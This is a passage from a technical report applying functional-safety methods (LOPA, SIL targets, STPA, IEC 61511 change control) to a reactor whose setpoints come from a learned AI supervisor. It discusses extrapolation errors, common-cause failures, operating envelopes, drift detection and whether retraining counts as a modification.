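The reactor meets its target by a factor of two with conventional control but misses it by a factor of 2.5 with the learned supervisor. To meet the target with the supervisor, the safety function would need a PFD of 10⁻⁵ / (0.5 × 0.01) = 0.002. Both this and its current PFD of 0.005 lie within SIL 2, so a specification that said only "SIL 2" would not show the shortfall.

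Generowicz (2016), in *Functional safety: the next edition of IEC 61511*, lists the ways to lower a PFD: testing more often, buying parts that fail less often, or adding a second valve in series. A hidden fault lasts for half the test interval on average, so the PFD of a function with no redundancy is roughly λT/2, where λ is the number of dangerous hidden faults a year and T is the interval in years. With λ = 0.01 and a yearly test, the PFD is about 0.005. To reach 0.002, technicians would have to test about every five months. The owner could instead leave the safety function unchanged and keep excursions below 0.2 a year.

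The relief valve needs as much scrutiny as the supervisor. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) gives it a PFD of 0.01 in the table for its LOPA textbook, but warns that the valve's effectiveness depends on its service. Many relief valves also have a block valve beside them, which staff close for maintenance. Bridges and colleagues report company studies in which the chance of finding a block valve wrongly closed was about 0.01 to 0.04, even with a tag marking it as sealed open. A later textbook therefore set the PFD of such an arrangement at 0.1 until the site proves a lower figure or installs something more reliable. At 0.1, the reactor would miss its target by a factor of five even with the old controller, so a neglected block valve can worsen the result more than the new supervisor does.

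### When demands come more than once a year

Multiplying the demand rate by the PFD works only while demands are rare. If the supervisor trips the reactor every month, the multiplication gives 12 × 0.005 = 0.06 failures to act a year. But the safety function develops only 0.01 dangerous faults a year, and the first demand after each fault exposes it, so the function can't fail to act more than about 0.01 times a year.

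For d demands a year, and counting each fault once, the rate at which a demand meets a failed safety function is

λ × [1 − (1 − e^(−dT)) / (dT)].

With the reactor's figures, λ = 0.01 and T = 1, the two calculations compare as follows:

| Demands a year | Demand rate × PFD | Full formula | Ruptures a year, after the relief valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.00048 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0.0021 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
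| 1 | 0.005 | 0.0037 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 12 | 0.06 | 0.0092 | 9.2 × 10⁻⁵ |

Multiplying the demand rate by the safety function's probability of failure on demand slightly overstates the risk up to about one demand a year and is badly wrong at twelve. At that rate, the result depends almost entirely on how often the safety function fails, and extra proof tests hardly help because the demands already reveal the faults.

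Under IEC's 2016 corrigendum, engineers should normally use the per-hour criteria for continuous operation when there is more than one demand a year. The reactor's 0.01 faults a year are about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, which is only SIL 1 on that scale, although the same hardware reached SIL 2 under low demand. The corrigendum also requires a SIL 2 function to keep working with one failed device under high demand, but not under low demand. If a supervisor causes frequent trips, the owner could therefore have to install a second feed valve.

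### How much credit ordinary control can earn

The figure of 0.1 control failures a year is mostly a convention. Clause 8.2.2 of IEC 61511 forbids a team to assume that a BPCS causes dangerous failures less often than 10⁻⁵ times an hour. That is about 0.088 times a year, which Marszal says most companies round to 0.1.

He also says that the clause draws complaints at every LOPA meeting, and that the complaints are right if only hardware is considered. At that rate, a small plant with 100 loops would have ten dangerous failures a year, which doesn't happen in practice. He thinks the margin covers human error, such as leaving a loop in manual, and loose control of changes to a BPCS. An owner who wants to claim a lower rate is in effect claiming a SIL 1 controller, and has to design, test and maintain it under IEC 61511.

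For a learned supervisor, the clause prevents the owner from entering 0.01 because the vendor's demonstration went well, but it still allows the owner to enter 0.1 when the true value is 0.5. The value usually comes from a company-wide table, and Marszal notes that whoever compiled the table did not look at the particular loop.

IEC also limits how much a team may rely on the BPCS as a safeguard. A protective action in the BPCS, such as an automatic cut in feed at 95 °C, can count for a risk reduction factor of at most 10 (a PFD of 0.1). Derbyshire and Primatech both confirm this cap. Clause 9.3.4, which Derbyshire quotes, also limits the number of such layers. The team may claim one BPCS layer if the BPCS caused the initial failure, and two if something else did, such as a failed pump.

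The learned supervisor is part of the BPCS, so the reactor's owner could count either the alarm at 90 °C or the automatic feed cut, but not both. Counting either one at full credit would reduce the calculated 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, well within the target, and would cost far less than rebuilding the SIS. The alarm would also need an operator who responds in time.

The credit depends on how independent the layers are. Marszal wants separate sensors, input cards, output cards and valves, but accepts a shared processor. His fault-tree calculations, which trace how combinations of faults lead to an accident, show that two layers sharing only the processor can together reduce risk by a factor of 100, but not 1,000. Bridges and colleagues also want separate processor cards, so that the layers share only the backplane, the board that connects the cards.

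A backup controller on standby does not count as a second protection layer under IEC 61511, because it shares components with the first controller and takes over only when something detects a failure. By the same reasoning, a second copy of a neural network cannot serve as a check on the first, because both copies would choose 95 °C given the same readings.

### What the failure frequency rests on

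The 0.1 figure is cautious, but it comes from decades of experience with conventional loops. There appears to be no comparable record for learned controllers in process plants. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023), which attempts to apply LOPA to people working with AI control systems, gives generic values for control loops and human error. Its PFD for a control loop is 0.01, ten times lower than the 2016 edition allows for a BPCS layer outside the standard. The paper also describes networks that use ranges instead of single probabilities. Ranges better reflect the uncertainty in a number nobody has measured, but someone still has to choose them.

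A frequency may not be the right way to measure this risk. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that software does not fail at random, and a learned supervisor's errors are likewise systematic. An average of 0.5 excursions a year could therefore mean four quiet years followed by several excursions in one hot summer. LOPA would give the same average if the excursions were spread evenly over time.

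The objection is serious, but it doesn't make the number useless. Engineers already assign frequencies to operator errors and frozen pipes, which also depend on circumstances. To estimate a frequency, they need enough operating time in conditions similar to future ones.

For a learned supervisor, that time is long. Suppose the owner wants 95% confidence that dangerous excursions occur less than 0.2 times a year, the most the existing safeguards can tolerate. If excursions occur at random, the reactor would have to run for 15 years without one, since e^(−0.2 × 15) is about 0.05. Showing a rate below 0.1 a year with the same confidence would take 30 years. Bridges and colleagues object that sites with 20 years of history already claim better values for ordinary loops than their records support. Ten identical reactors could collect 15 years of experience in 18 months, but they might all run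 through the same mild summer, leaving the supervisor untested in hotter weather.

Evidence that the assumed rate is too low can emerge faster. If the true rate were 0.1 a year, the chance of two or more excursions in the first two years would be under 2%, so an owner who sees two should stop relying on that rate. The demand records that the 2016 edition requires would show any excursions that reached the SIS. Bridges and colleagues want plants to report near misses too, including every occasion on which only the last one or two safeguards remained. They estimate that there should be 20 to 100 such reports for each accident, but industry files about two.

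An owner without data can make the cruder assumption of one dangerous excursion a year. The safety function then needs a PFD of 10⁻⁵ / (1 × 0.01) = 0.001, the most demanding value in SIL 2. This costs money but requires much less trust in the network. In *When AI Safety Meets Process Safety*, the consultant Koelemij (2026) defends the process safety principle behind this approach, which is to assume that every operator, controller and program will eventually be wrong and to keep the protection outside the AI.

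### Whether the safeguards fail independently

LOPA also assumes that the initiating event does not make the protection layers less reliable. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) states that the layers must be independent of each other and of the initiating events. *Cyber LOPA* (2020) drops this assumption for cyberattacks, which can reach the control and safety systems at the same time. A learned supervisor may violate the assumption even without an attack.

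Suppose one in 50 of the supervisor's dangerous excursions has a cause that also disables the safety function, such as deposits on both temperature sensors that make them read low. The safety function then fails in about 2.5% of excursions instead of 0.5%, which raises the rupture rate by about the same factor as the fivefold rise in excursions. The reactor would have 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.025 = 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ ruptures a year, more than twelve times the target. Improving the safety function's own PFD to 0.002 would lower that only to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, because better hardware of the same kind would not remove the shared cause.

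Sensors are the most familiar link between the control system and the SIS. In its rules for very high risk reduction, the IEC corrigendum warns that the two can fail from a common cause when they use the same type of sensor. Marszal adds that two separate connections to the same vessel can still plug at the same time. Conventional loops have this weakness too, but a developer who wants more data may be tempted to also feed the SIS readings to the supervisor.

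The weather can be another link. Warm cooling water may take the supervisor outside its training data and, at the same time, reduce the cooling that slows a runaway. The weaker cooling shortens the process safety time, so a safety function that closes the valve as specified may still act too late.

The relief valve's PFD has a similar limit. In 2014 a reactor exploded during a restart at Shell's Moerdijk plant in the Netherlands. According to Leveson, no protective device had failed. The pressure rose faster than the relief devices could handle, after an automatic system had closed the route by which gas normally escaped. A PFD of 0.01 accounts for the chance that a valve sticks, but not for the chance that it is too small for the runaway reaction. If the reactor's designers sized the valve for an excursion from 80 °C, the PFD is of little use in judging whether the valve can handle one that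 begins at 95 °C.

Bridges and colleagues say that engineers cannot use LOPA when safeguards depend on each other, and need fault trees or event trees, which can represent shared causes. These methods handle a known link between sensors well. To use them for a learned supervisor, an engineer would still have to know which conditions produce bad setpoints and how often the same conditions weaken the SIS or the relief valve.

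### STPA and the published attempts on machine learning

Analysts can use STPA, the method that six cyber agencies recommended in 2026, to look for those conditions without needing a frequency. Once they have listed the unsafe commands, they ask what could lead a controller to give them. Leveson, who developed the method, says one possible cause is that the controller's model of the plant is wrong. For example, the reactor's supervisor might raise the setpoint because its training records show a clean cooling jacket, while the real one has fouled.

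The best evidence that STPA finds more than a HAZOP comes from a 2022 study of a fertiliser plant, described by Leveson. An expert team carried out a HAZOP on the plant's carbon dioxide removal system before it started up, producing 436 actions. The plant later had a hydrogen fire. The HAZOP had missed that a seal-gas valve needed to shut when a downstream unit tripped. A separate STPA team, less than half the size, identified the causes in less than half the time, without knowing about the fire.

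Leveson has a stake in the result, which comes from one comparison on one system. She acknowledges that scientific comparisons in the process industry are only beginning. The plant also had conventional automation. Still, the HAZOP's omissions included unsafe controller logic and conflicts between controllers, which are the flaws an owner would worry about in a learned supervisor. Leveson expects AI to make it even harder for operators to supervise automation.

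STPA produces rules for the controller but no failure rate, so an owner would still need LOPA or a fault tree to decide how reliable the safety function must be.

No HAZOP, LOPA or STPA of a learned controller in a working process plant seems to have been published by late 2026. The nearest attempts come from other fields. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) extends the search for causes to how developers collect and process their data. For the reactor, a team would then ask whether the five years of records include a hot summer. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applies STPA to products that use machine learning, and uses language models because the method takes so much expert labour. Some recent process-safety research instead applies AI to hazard analysis. *Digital Twins and Artificial Intelligence for HAZOP Enhancement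 in Process Safety* (2026), for example, reviews AI as an aid to the people who carry out a HAZOP.

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed adaptation for a learned controller. It covers reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, and uses a simulated delivery drone as its test case. Because nobody can read the control logic out of the network, the researchers divided the mission into phases and tested each separately for commands that were missing, the wrong size, or given at the wrong time or in the wrong context. Their method then adds sensor noise, delays and wind in steps to find where the controller becomes unsafe, and uses the results to retrain it and set its operating limits.

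The same procedure could be tried on the reactor. The phases would be heating, reaction and cooling, and the disturbances would include warm cooling water, a fouled jacket and a sensor that reads low. Senczyszyn and colleagues say that the method gives no formal guarantee for an arbitrary network. A simulated reactor also includes only the chemistry its modellers put in. Leveson writes that everyone at Moerdijk believed the two substances that reacted in the vessel could not react with each other.

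## Learned controllers operating outside their training data

A fault tree for the reactor has to include the conditions under which the learned supervisor writes bad setpoints. The obvious candidates are conditions missing from its training data, where it has to extrapolate.

### Why plant records cover so little

One reading a minute for five years gives about 2.6 million readings. Nearly all of them describe the same few conditions, because the control loop is designed to hold the temperature at its setpoint. If the plant has always run between 70 and 80 °C, the records cover only that range. At the 0.1 dangerous excursions a year assumed for conventional control, there is about a 40% chance of at least one in five years. A 20-minute excursion would supply 20 of the 2.6 million readings. The safety function also cuts the feed at 100 °C, so a well-protected plant has almost no record of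 what happens above that temperature.

The control loop can also hide cause and effect. When the cooling water warms up, the controller opens the valve further and the reactor stays at 80 °C. The records then show the valve moving while the temperature stays constant, so a model fitted to them may underestimate the valve's effect.

Engineers get better data by deliberately disturbing the plant. In *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima*, Dake, Bindlish and Rawlings (2026) did this on a simulated vinyl acetate plant, varying the feeds by 30% either way and the reactor temperature over a span of 85 degrees. They note that real plants seldom permit such aggressive tests.

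Start-ups and changes of product grade take a plant outside its normal operating range, but they are infrequent. *HOFLON* (Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz, 2025) reports that plants have long relied on a handful of expert operators to carry them out by hand, and that many of those experts are retiring. The logs record the operators' actions but may not include everything they noticed.

### What a model predicts beyond its data

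Suppose a model knows the reaction rate only at 70 and 80 °C and draws a straight line through the two points. The true rate doubles every 10 °C. With the rate at 70 °C set to 1:

| Temperature | True rate | Straight line | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 °C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 75 °C | 1.4 | 1.5 | +6% |
| 80 °C | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 85 °C | 2.8 | 2.5 | −12% |
| 90 °C | 4.0 | 3.0 | −25% |
| 95 °C | 5.7 | 3.5 | −38% |

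In a test at 75 °C, the model would predict slightly too much heat, which is a safe error. Above 80 °C it predicts too little, and the error grows with temperature. This happens with any curve that bends upward, so good results inside the range are weak evidence of the direction of the error outside it.

At 95 °C the reaction releases 2.8 times as much heat as at 80 °C, while the line predicts 1.75 times. At the same flow, the water removes 25% more heat because the temperature difference between vessel and water is larger. Extra water must therefore raise cooling by a further factor of 2.3, while the model predicts 1.4. A supervisor that relied on the line would greatly overestimate the cooling left in reserve.

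A straight line can be a fair stand-in for a neural network outside its training data, even though networks can fit curves. Many networks consist of units called ReLUs, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. The output of these networks is made up of straight pieces, and training bends it into a curve only where there are data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that the predictions of such networks approach a straight line along any direction away from the origin. The proof covers very wide two-layer networks under idealised training. In experiments with other depths and widths, predictions became almost perfectly linear immediately outside the training range.

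Even a network that had learned the reactor's curve perfectly up to 80 °C would predict only 4.1 at 95 °C, which is 28% too low, if it continued at the slope the curve has at 80 °C. Tanh units, another common type, level off for large inputs, so the rate predicted by a network built from them would eventually stop rising.

Xu and colleagues also showed that ReLU networks can extrapolate correctly if the true relationship is linear and the training data vary in every direction. When one input stayed constant during training, the errors were much larger, even for a linear relationship. A good control loop keeps its variable constant, so a network trained on data from that loop can have the same problem.

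One remedy is to build known physics into the model. The logarithm of the reactor's rate rises linearly with temperature, so a model fitted to the logarithm at 70 and 80 °C correctly predicts a rate of 5.7 at 95 °C. This works only while the assumed physics holds, so a side reaction that starts at 90 °C would make the prediction wrong.

A learned controller can also move outside its training data when the weather is not the cause. Durkin and colleagues explain the problem for programs that learn from old logs by estimating the long-term reward of each possible action. Beyond 80 °C, where the logs contain no data, some estimates will be too high and others too low. The program selects the action with the highest estimate, which tends to be an overestimate, and training then spreads the error to its other estimates. Durkin and colleagues address this by penalizing moves away from the region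 that past runs covered. In simulations of a polymer reactor's start-up and a paper machine's grade change, the controller on average outperformed the best run in the historical data. However, a large enough predicted reward can outweigh the penalty, so it is not a hard limit.

### Experiments under changed conditions

The clearest recent demonstration comes from laser heating of steel, which is much faster than a reactor process but has the same kind of temperature limit. In *Model predictive control for laser thermal processing*, Halilovic, Zhang and Tartakovsky (2026) trained a network to predict the peak temperature and used it in a predictive controller that adjusts the laser's power. The controller was meant to keep the temperature from exceeding 800 K. They trained one version of the network only on smooth laser paths and another on a mixture that included sharp corners, then tested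 both in a detailed simulation on a diagonal path that was in neither training set.

| | Smooth paths only | Sharp corners added |
|---|---|---|
| Typical prediction error in offline tests, new path | 13.0 K | 14.2 K |
| Largest excess over the limit, new path | 51 K | 1.4 K |
| Largest excess over the limit, familiar paths | none | 5.8 K |

Where the new path doubled back over hot metal, the first version underpredicted the temperature by up to 91 K, and the controller failed to cut the power in time. The offline tests had given some warning. This version's typical error was about three times as large on the new path as on familiar ones, and its worst error there was 80 K. But the two versions had similar average errors on the new path. The tests used random power levels, which rarely put the metal near 800 K at a corner, whereas the controller held it close to the limit all the time. A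 supervisor that maximises output would likewise keep the reactor near the top of its range, where there are few records.

A learned controller can perform much worse when conditions change greatly. *Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales* (2026) trains networks to imitate a slower predictive controller that adjusts a nuclear reactor's power to demand. Some test demands were so abrupt that even the original controller could not stay within the safety margins. On familiar kinds of demand, the networks' violations were 1.2 to 1.4 times as large as the original controller's. On unfamiliar kinds, they were 10 to 24 times as large, with wide variation between training runs. Adding a safety mechanism reduced the networks' violations to the original controller's level.

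Small departures from the training data can be harmless. In *Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control* (2025), learned temperature models still followed the measurements reasonably well just outside their training range, but they deteriorated when the pattern of control inputs was also unfamiliar. The purely physics-based model was poor both inside and outside that range, so basing a model on physics does not guarantee accuracy.

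Some learned controllers have done well under new conditions. *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (2026) tested a controller for fusion plasma on two simulated plants that responded differently from the one used in training. The controller's error stayed at about 5%, even for targets outside the training range. *Generalist AI Control* (2026) tested a learned controller on a simulated stirred-tank reactor with measurement noise that was absent from its training. The controller held the reactor closer to target than a conventional linear controller did.

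These results suggest that learned controllers do not always fail outside their training data. Feedback probably helps, because a controller that keeps receiving the true temperature can correct part of its error. But both studies mainly report average tracking error, which can hide large violations. Halilovic's first network also had a tolerable average error, yet it exceeded the limit by 51 K at one corner.

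### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

If a plant could recognise unfamiliar conditions in time, it could switch the learned supervisor off. The most direct method measures how far the current readings lie from the training data. Let z₁ and z₂ be two readings, each expressed in standard deviations from its training average, and let ρ be the correlation between them in the training data. The distance d follows from

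d² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²).

On the reactor, warm cooling water normally goes with a wide-open valve, so suppose ρ is 0.9. If both readings are 1.5 standard deviations above average, d is about 1.5, as on an ordinary warm day. If the water temperature is 1.5 standard deviations above average and the valve opening is 1.5 below, d is about 6.7, although neither reading is unusual by itself. The second case deserves an alarm because, if a small flow of warm water is enough to hold 80 °C, the reaction is releasing less heat than it should, and unreacted feed may be building up.

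Plants that make several products have several normal states, which makes distance from the training data harder to use. In *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems*, Islam and Carden (2026) tested autoencoders on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant used as a benchmark for three decades. An autoencoder compresses the plant's 52 readings into fewer numbers and then reconstructs them. A large reconstruction error means that the readings do not fit the training data. An autoencoder trained on three product grades together missed the deviation in 77.8% of the stress scenarios, because it treated readings that were normal for any of the grades as normal. Separate autoencoders for each grade detected the deviation in all of the scenarios.

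The detector got a perfect score in a stress test where Islam and Carden used changeovers between grades as a stand-in for abnormal operation, so it would presumably also sound an alarm at every planned changeover. They also set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of the errors in normal operation, so about 5% of normal readings would trigger an alarm. With a reading every three minutes, that is about 24 false alarms a day. Operators would soon ignore them, or the owner would raise the threshold and the detector would miss more real deviations.

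Distance also depends only on the sensor readings. If the cooling-water sensor reads 8 °C low, water at 28 °C looks like water at 20 °C and the detector raises no alarm. The detector would also miss an impurity in the feed that no instrument measures.

Developers can also train an ensemble of networks from different random starting weights and treat disagreement between them as a warning. But the networks share their training data and design, so they can all make the same error. Twenty ReLU networks that had learned the reactor's curve up to 80 °C would probably extend it in much the same straight line and agree on a rate of about 4 at 95 °C.

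Dake and colleagues found a related failure inside the training range. They trained 20 networks for each version of their vinyl acetate model and used each one to find the most profitable operating point. The spread in their predictions was barely visible on a graph, and the models passed the usual validation checks. But the worst recommended operating points lost about 30% of the attainable profit with models that included known physics, and over 50% with purely learned ones. A check for extrapolation would not have flagged any of these points, but the recommended setpoints differed widely, so comparing them instead of the predictions might have exposed the problem. The experiment measured lost profit rather than danger, but a supervisor that searches a learned model for the best setpoint can misjudge a temperature limit in the same way.

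Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to set a margin for its new forecasts. Suppose an engineer has 99 test runs not used in training, and ranks them by how far the model underpredicted the peak temperature. If the 95th smallest underprediction is 4 °C, the engineer adds 4 °C to every new forecast. The true peak then has at least a 95% chance of being at or below the corrected forecast, provided the new run comes from the same mix of conditions as the test runs.

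That condition fails when the plant leaves its familiar range, which is when the margin matters most. Halilovic and colleagues set a 13 K margin in a similar way for their second network, and this removed the remaining violations on all the paths they tested. They state that the margin is not designed to cover the larger errors that unfamiliar paths can cause. A 13 K margin would have been far too small for the first network's 91 K.

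*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek et al., 2026) measured how quickly this kind of protection weakens. Its method approves a learned controller, rejects it or abstains, in which case a conventional controller runs the plant. In tests on the Tennessee Eastman process and a simulated paper mill, 4.4% of the approved controllers were unsafe under the conditions specified in advance. The figure rose to 7.2% when conditions shifted by 10%, and to 19.4% when they shifted by 30%. Recalibration with newer data lowered the last figure to 9.2%, but a plant has to operate under the new conditions to collect that data. Approval based on an ensemble did worse even without a shift, with 8.6% of approved controllers unsafe, and it left more cases undecided.

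### Specifying an operating envelope

In their joint guidance, CISA and its partners advise owners to learn where the AI fails and to test it. Owners should begin with simple test setups and move on to realistic systems outside production, including hardware in the loop, where real control equipment runs against a simulated plant. This is a sensible way to find out what the supervisor does at 95 °C, but the agencies don't explain how to find the failure states, which conditions to test, or how much testing is enough. The choice of conditions matters because Halilovic's first network would have passed even a very realistic test that used only familiar paths.

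The agencies also ask for thresholds at which a plant returns to control without AI, and give the example of a system whose outputs fall below performance and safety thresholds. Checking outputs alone can miss extrapolation. A setpoint of 84 °C may be fine in a cool week but dangerous when the cooling water is at 28 °C, so the check also has to include the conditions in which the supervisor produced the setpoint.

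Functional-safety engineers would start by writing those conditions down. IEC 61511 contains no rules for training data, and the supervisor belongs to the ordinary control system, so the owner does not have to write a safety requirements specification for it. But the same discipline carries over easily: state the range in which the supervisor may operate, test it at the edges, and define what happens when the plant leaves the range. For the reactor, with illustrative figures, the result might look like this:

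| Condition | Operating envelope | Test at the boundary | Action on leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling water | 8 to 25 °C | Simulated runs at 25 and 28 °C, with a clean and a fouled jacket | Fixed setpoint of 80 °C, feed cut by a fifth |
| Reactor temperature | 70 to 82 °C | Simulated rises with the cooling valve almost fully open | The same, and call the operator |
| Distance d from the training data | Below 4 | Simulated build-up of unreacted feed | Supervisor off, operator checks for unreacted feed |
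| Phase of operation | Steady production | Handover at the end of a start-up | Operators follow the existing procedure |

The table should include the distance because separate limits on each variable still allow combinations at which the plant has never run. With ten variables, the limits form a box with 1,024 corners, most of which probably contain no data.

The last column needs the most thought. Freezing the supervisor's latest setpoint is easy, but it might hold the setpoint at 84 °C just as the water gets too warm. Returning to 80 °C is better but not sufficient. With water at 28 °C, the temperature difference shrinks from 60 to 52 degrees and a given flow removes 13% less heat, so the table also includes a feed reduction.

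The conventional controller that takes over may not be safe in unusual conditions either. By Jang and colleagues' measure, ordinary feedback controllers were unsafe in 22.3% of cases, and a cautious form of predictive control, similar to their fallback, was unsafe in 11.2%. Their system handed over to the fallback in 11.4% of simulated runs. Each handover disturbs the plant a little, so an envelope that is too tight adds unnecessary disturbances.

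Jang and colleagues' "deployment contract" is the closest published equivalent to such a specification for a process plant. It states the mix of normal and stressful conditions, the highest acceptable chance of failure, the confidence required and the fallback controller. To test the boundary, the method concentrates simulated runs on conditions where the controller is close to failing. It needed about 152 runs, compared with 185 to 320 for the rival approval methods. They present it as an extra check for plants with validated simulators, and say it should not replace certification in regulated sectors.

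A safety engineer would find the contract's default too lenient for a hazardous reactor, since a controller can fail in one of every 20 specified scenarios and still count as safe. The contract also describes a probability distribution rather than fixed limits, so an operator could not tell from it whether the supervisor should be running at a given moment. An operator can tell from a table like the reactor's, but its limits are only as reliable as the data and simulations used to set them. An owner without a trustworthy simulation of hot weather can still set the limit at 25 °C and use the old control program during the hottest weeks.

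## Drift, retraining and change control

An operating envelope describes the plant as it was when engineers tested the controller, but plants change. Deposits build up in the reactor's cooling jacket, the owner switches to another feed supplier, and a temperature sensor slowly loses its calibration. A supervisor that chose good setpoints in January may choose bad ones in June, even when every reading is inside the envelope. Drift usually develops over weeks or months, unlike a sudden change in conditions, so there is often time to detect it. Correcting it is harder, because retraining replaces the program that engineers tested.

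### Why a model goes out of date

New feedstock changes the model's inputs. If a new supplier's feed is more concentrated and an instrument measures the concentration, the model at least receives the new value, though it may have learned from few records of such feed.

Fouling changes the relation between inputs and outputs. The same valve opening and water temperature remove less heat than before, so the old records no longer describe the plant. An ageing catalyst has a similar effect, because it produces less reaction at the same temperature.

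A new feedstock can look like a changed relation between inputs and outputs if no instrument measures the difference. Rebello, Fontana and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Real-time optimization with online learning for pressure swing adsorption*, using a simulated unit that separates methane from carbon dioxide. A neural network predicted the results of each operating point, but its inputs did not include the feed's composition. When the carbon dioxide in the feed rose from 40% to 50%, the methane's purity fell from 92.3% to 76.9%, while the network still predicted 92.3%.

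A biased sensor is different because the process itself hasn't changed. If the reactor's temperature sensor reads 3 °C low, the loop holds the contents at 83 °C while the screen shows 80. Retraining on those readings would build the sensor's error into the model. When the model's error grows, the owner should find the cause before deciding whether to retrain, and recalibrate the sensor if it is biased.

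### A cumulative-sum test on the reactor

Suppose the supervisor forecasts the peak temperature after each increase in feed and keeps that forecast 3 °C below the reactor's limit. Once a week an engineer calculates e(t), the average amount by which the real peaks exceeded the forecasts. Fouling makes this error grow by 0.1 °C a week, so in week 30 it reaches 3 °C, the whole margin.

The cumulative-sum test adds up the part of each error above an allowance k:

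S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + e(t) − k)

An alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold h. With k = 0.5, h = 3 and no noise, S stays at zero for the first five weeks. From week 6 to week 12 it rises through 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1.0, 1.5, 2.1 and 2.8, and in week 13 it reaches 3.6, when the error is 1.3 °C. A plain alarm set at 1.3 °C would sound in the same week, but a single odd reading could also set it off, whereas a small error has to persist before S exceeds h.

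The warning time depends heavily on how fast the plant changes:

| Growth in error per week | Alarm | Margin used up | Time left to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 °C | Week 21 | Week 60 | 39 weeks |
| 0.1 °C | Week 13 | Week 30 | 17 weeks |
| 0.3 °C | Week 6 | Week 10 | 4 weeks |
| 1 °C | Week 3 | Week 3 | None |

An engineer can read a temperature immediately, but many models forecast something that only a laboratory can measure, such as the amount of unreacted feed. If the engineer received the errors in the table two weeks late, the time left would shrink from 17 weeks to 15 in the second row and from four to two in the third. In the last row, the alarm would come two weeks after the margin was used up. Infrequent samples also delay the alarm. If the error grows by 0.1 °C a week and is measured every four weeks, the alarm comes in week 20.

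Noise causes false alarms. If the weekly errors scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1 °C, a standard approximation gives about one false alarm every 118 weeks. With a standard deviation of 2 °C, it gives about one every 12 weeks, and the operators would soon stop believing the alarms. At a standard deviation of 1 °C, raising h to 5 reduces false alarms to about one in 18 years and delays the noise-free alarm only from week 13 to week 15.

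The test can miss a temperature sensor that drifts low, because the measured peaks look normal while the reactor runs hot. Comparing its readings with those from the separate sensor in the safety instrumented system (SIS) would reveal the difference, unless both sensors had drifted together.

Rebello and colleagues used a similar running sum to decide when to retrain. In one simulation, the sorbent (the material that traps the carbon dioxide) slowly lost capacity. The sum reached its threshold after 47 cycles, about 65 cycles before the purity would have fallen below its 90% limit. After the sudden change in feed, the purity fell below the limit within two cycles, but the signal to retrain came after 21. Much of that delay was deliberate, because the test skipped the first 15 cycles and then waited for five in a row above the threshold. Their formula also has no allowance k, so on a real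 plant ordinary noise would eventually push the sum over any threshold.

### How much accuracy models have lost

Ashraf, Ansar and colleagues (2026), in *From drift to adaptation to the failed ML model*, trained networks on January data from a coal-fired power plant in Pakistan to predict the pressure difference across a 660-megawatt unit's air preheater. In tests, the networks explained about 98% of the variation. Between 7 and 10 April, the networks' average daily error exceeded twice the test error three times in a row, which met the study's criterion for failure.

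The researchers had no data from February or March, so the networks may have failed earlier than the results show. The interval between readings had also changed from ten minutes to eight, so the plant may not have caused all of the loss.

*Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) tested an anomaly detector on a water-treatment testbed. The detector, trained on data from 2015, gave three to four false alarms an hour on data from 2017, too many for practical use. Recalibrating it with newer data did not help, which suggested that the testbed itself had changed, and the researchers concluded that the detector needed retraining.

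Both studies concern models that predict or monitor. No comparable measurements seem to have been published for a learned controller on a working process plant. The ageing simulation did involve choosing operating points. Keeping the original point would have lowered purity from 92.7% to 83.3% by the time the sorbent had lost half its capacity.

### Continuous updating and formal modification

CISA and its partners respond to drift mainly by recommending updates. In section 4.1 of the joint guidance, they tell owners to "continuously update and refine AI models with new OT data" and to validate the models in simulation before deployment. They mention using an existing change management process for the recommendations of passive AI systems, but not for new versions of the model. Continuous updating would also increase a risk listed in their risk table, the uncertainty from automated decisions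 that change over time.

Functional-safety engineers assume the opposite, that a working system should stay as it is until someone has reviewed a change. Clause 17 of IEC 61511 sets out the procedure for modifying the safety instrumented system (SIS). The first edition (IEC, 2003) requires an analysis of how the modification affects functional safety. If it does affect safety, the engineers must return to the first life-cycle stage it affects, which may be the hazard study. The clause is still in the 2016 edition.

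The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has a broader rule on management of change. The US Department of Energy's handbook section *Management of Change* (1996) reproduces the rule's opening, which requires employers to have written procedures for changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, except "replacements in kind". The Environmental Protection Agency's version, reprinted in J. J. Keller's *Management of change* (2024), is almost identical.

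| | Joint guidance | IEC 61511, clause 17 | US rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it applies to | AI models in OT | Modifications to the SIS | Changes to a covered hazardous process |
| Before the change | Validation in simulation | Analysis of the impact on functional safety | Technical basis, and impact on safety and health |
| Approval | None specified for model updates | Authorisation before work starts | Authorisation requirements settled beforehand |
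| Other duties | Monitoring of performance | Tests of the change and of the parts left unmodified | Revised procedures, and training for affected staff |

An owner could in principle follow the recommendations together by updating a model often and reviewing each update, but a full hazard review every week is unrealistic. An owner who follows the joint guidance literally will probably skip the reviews or let them become a formality.

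### Whether retraining counts as a modification

Clause 17 itself doesn't apply to the learned supervisor, which belongs to the BPCS. IEC's 2003 edition covered changes to the BPCS only in a note, which recommended checking whether they would alter the kind or frequency of demands on the SIS. According to Primatech, the 2016 edition requires owners to have procedures that identify changes affecting the requirements on the SIS.

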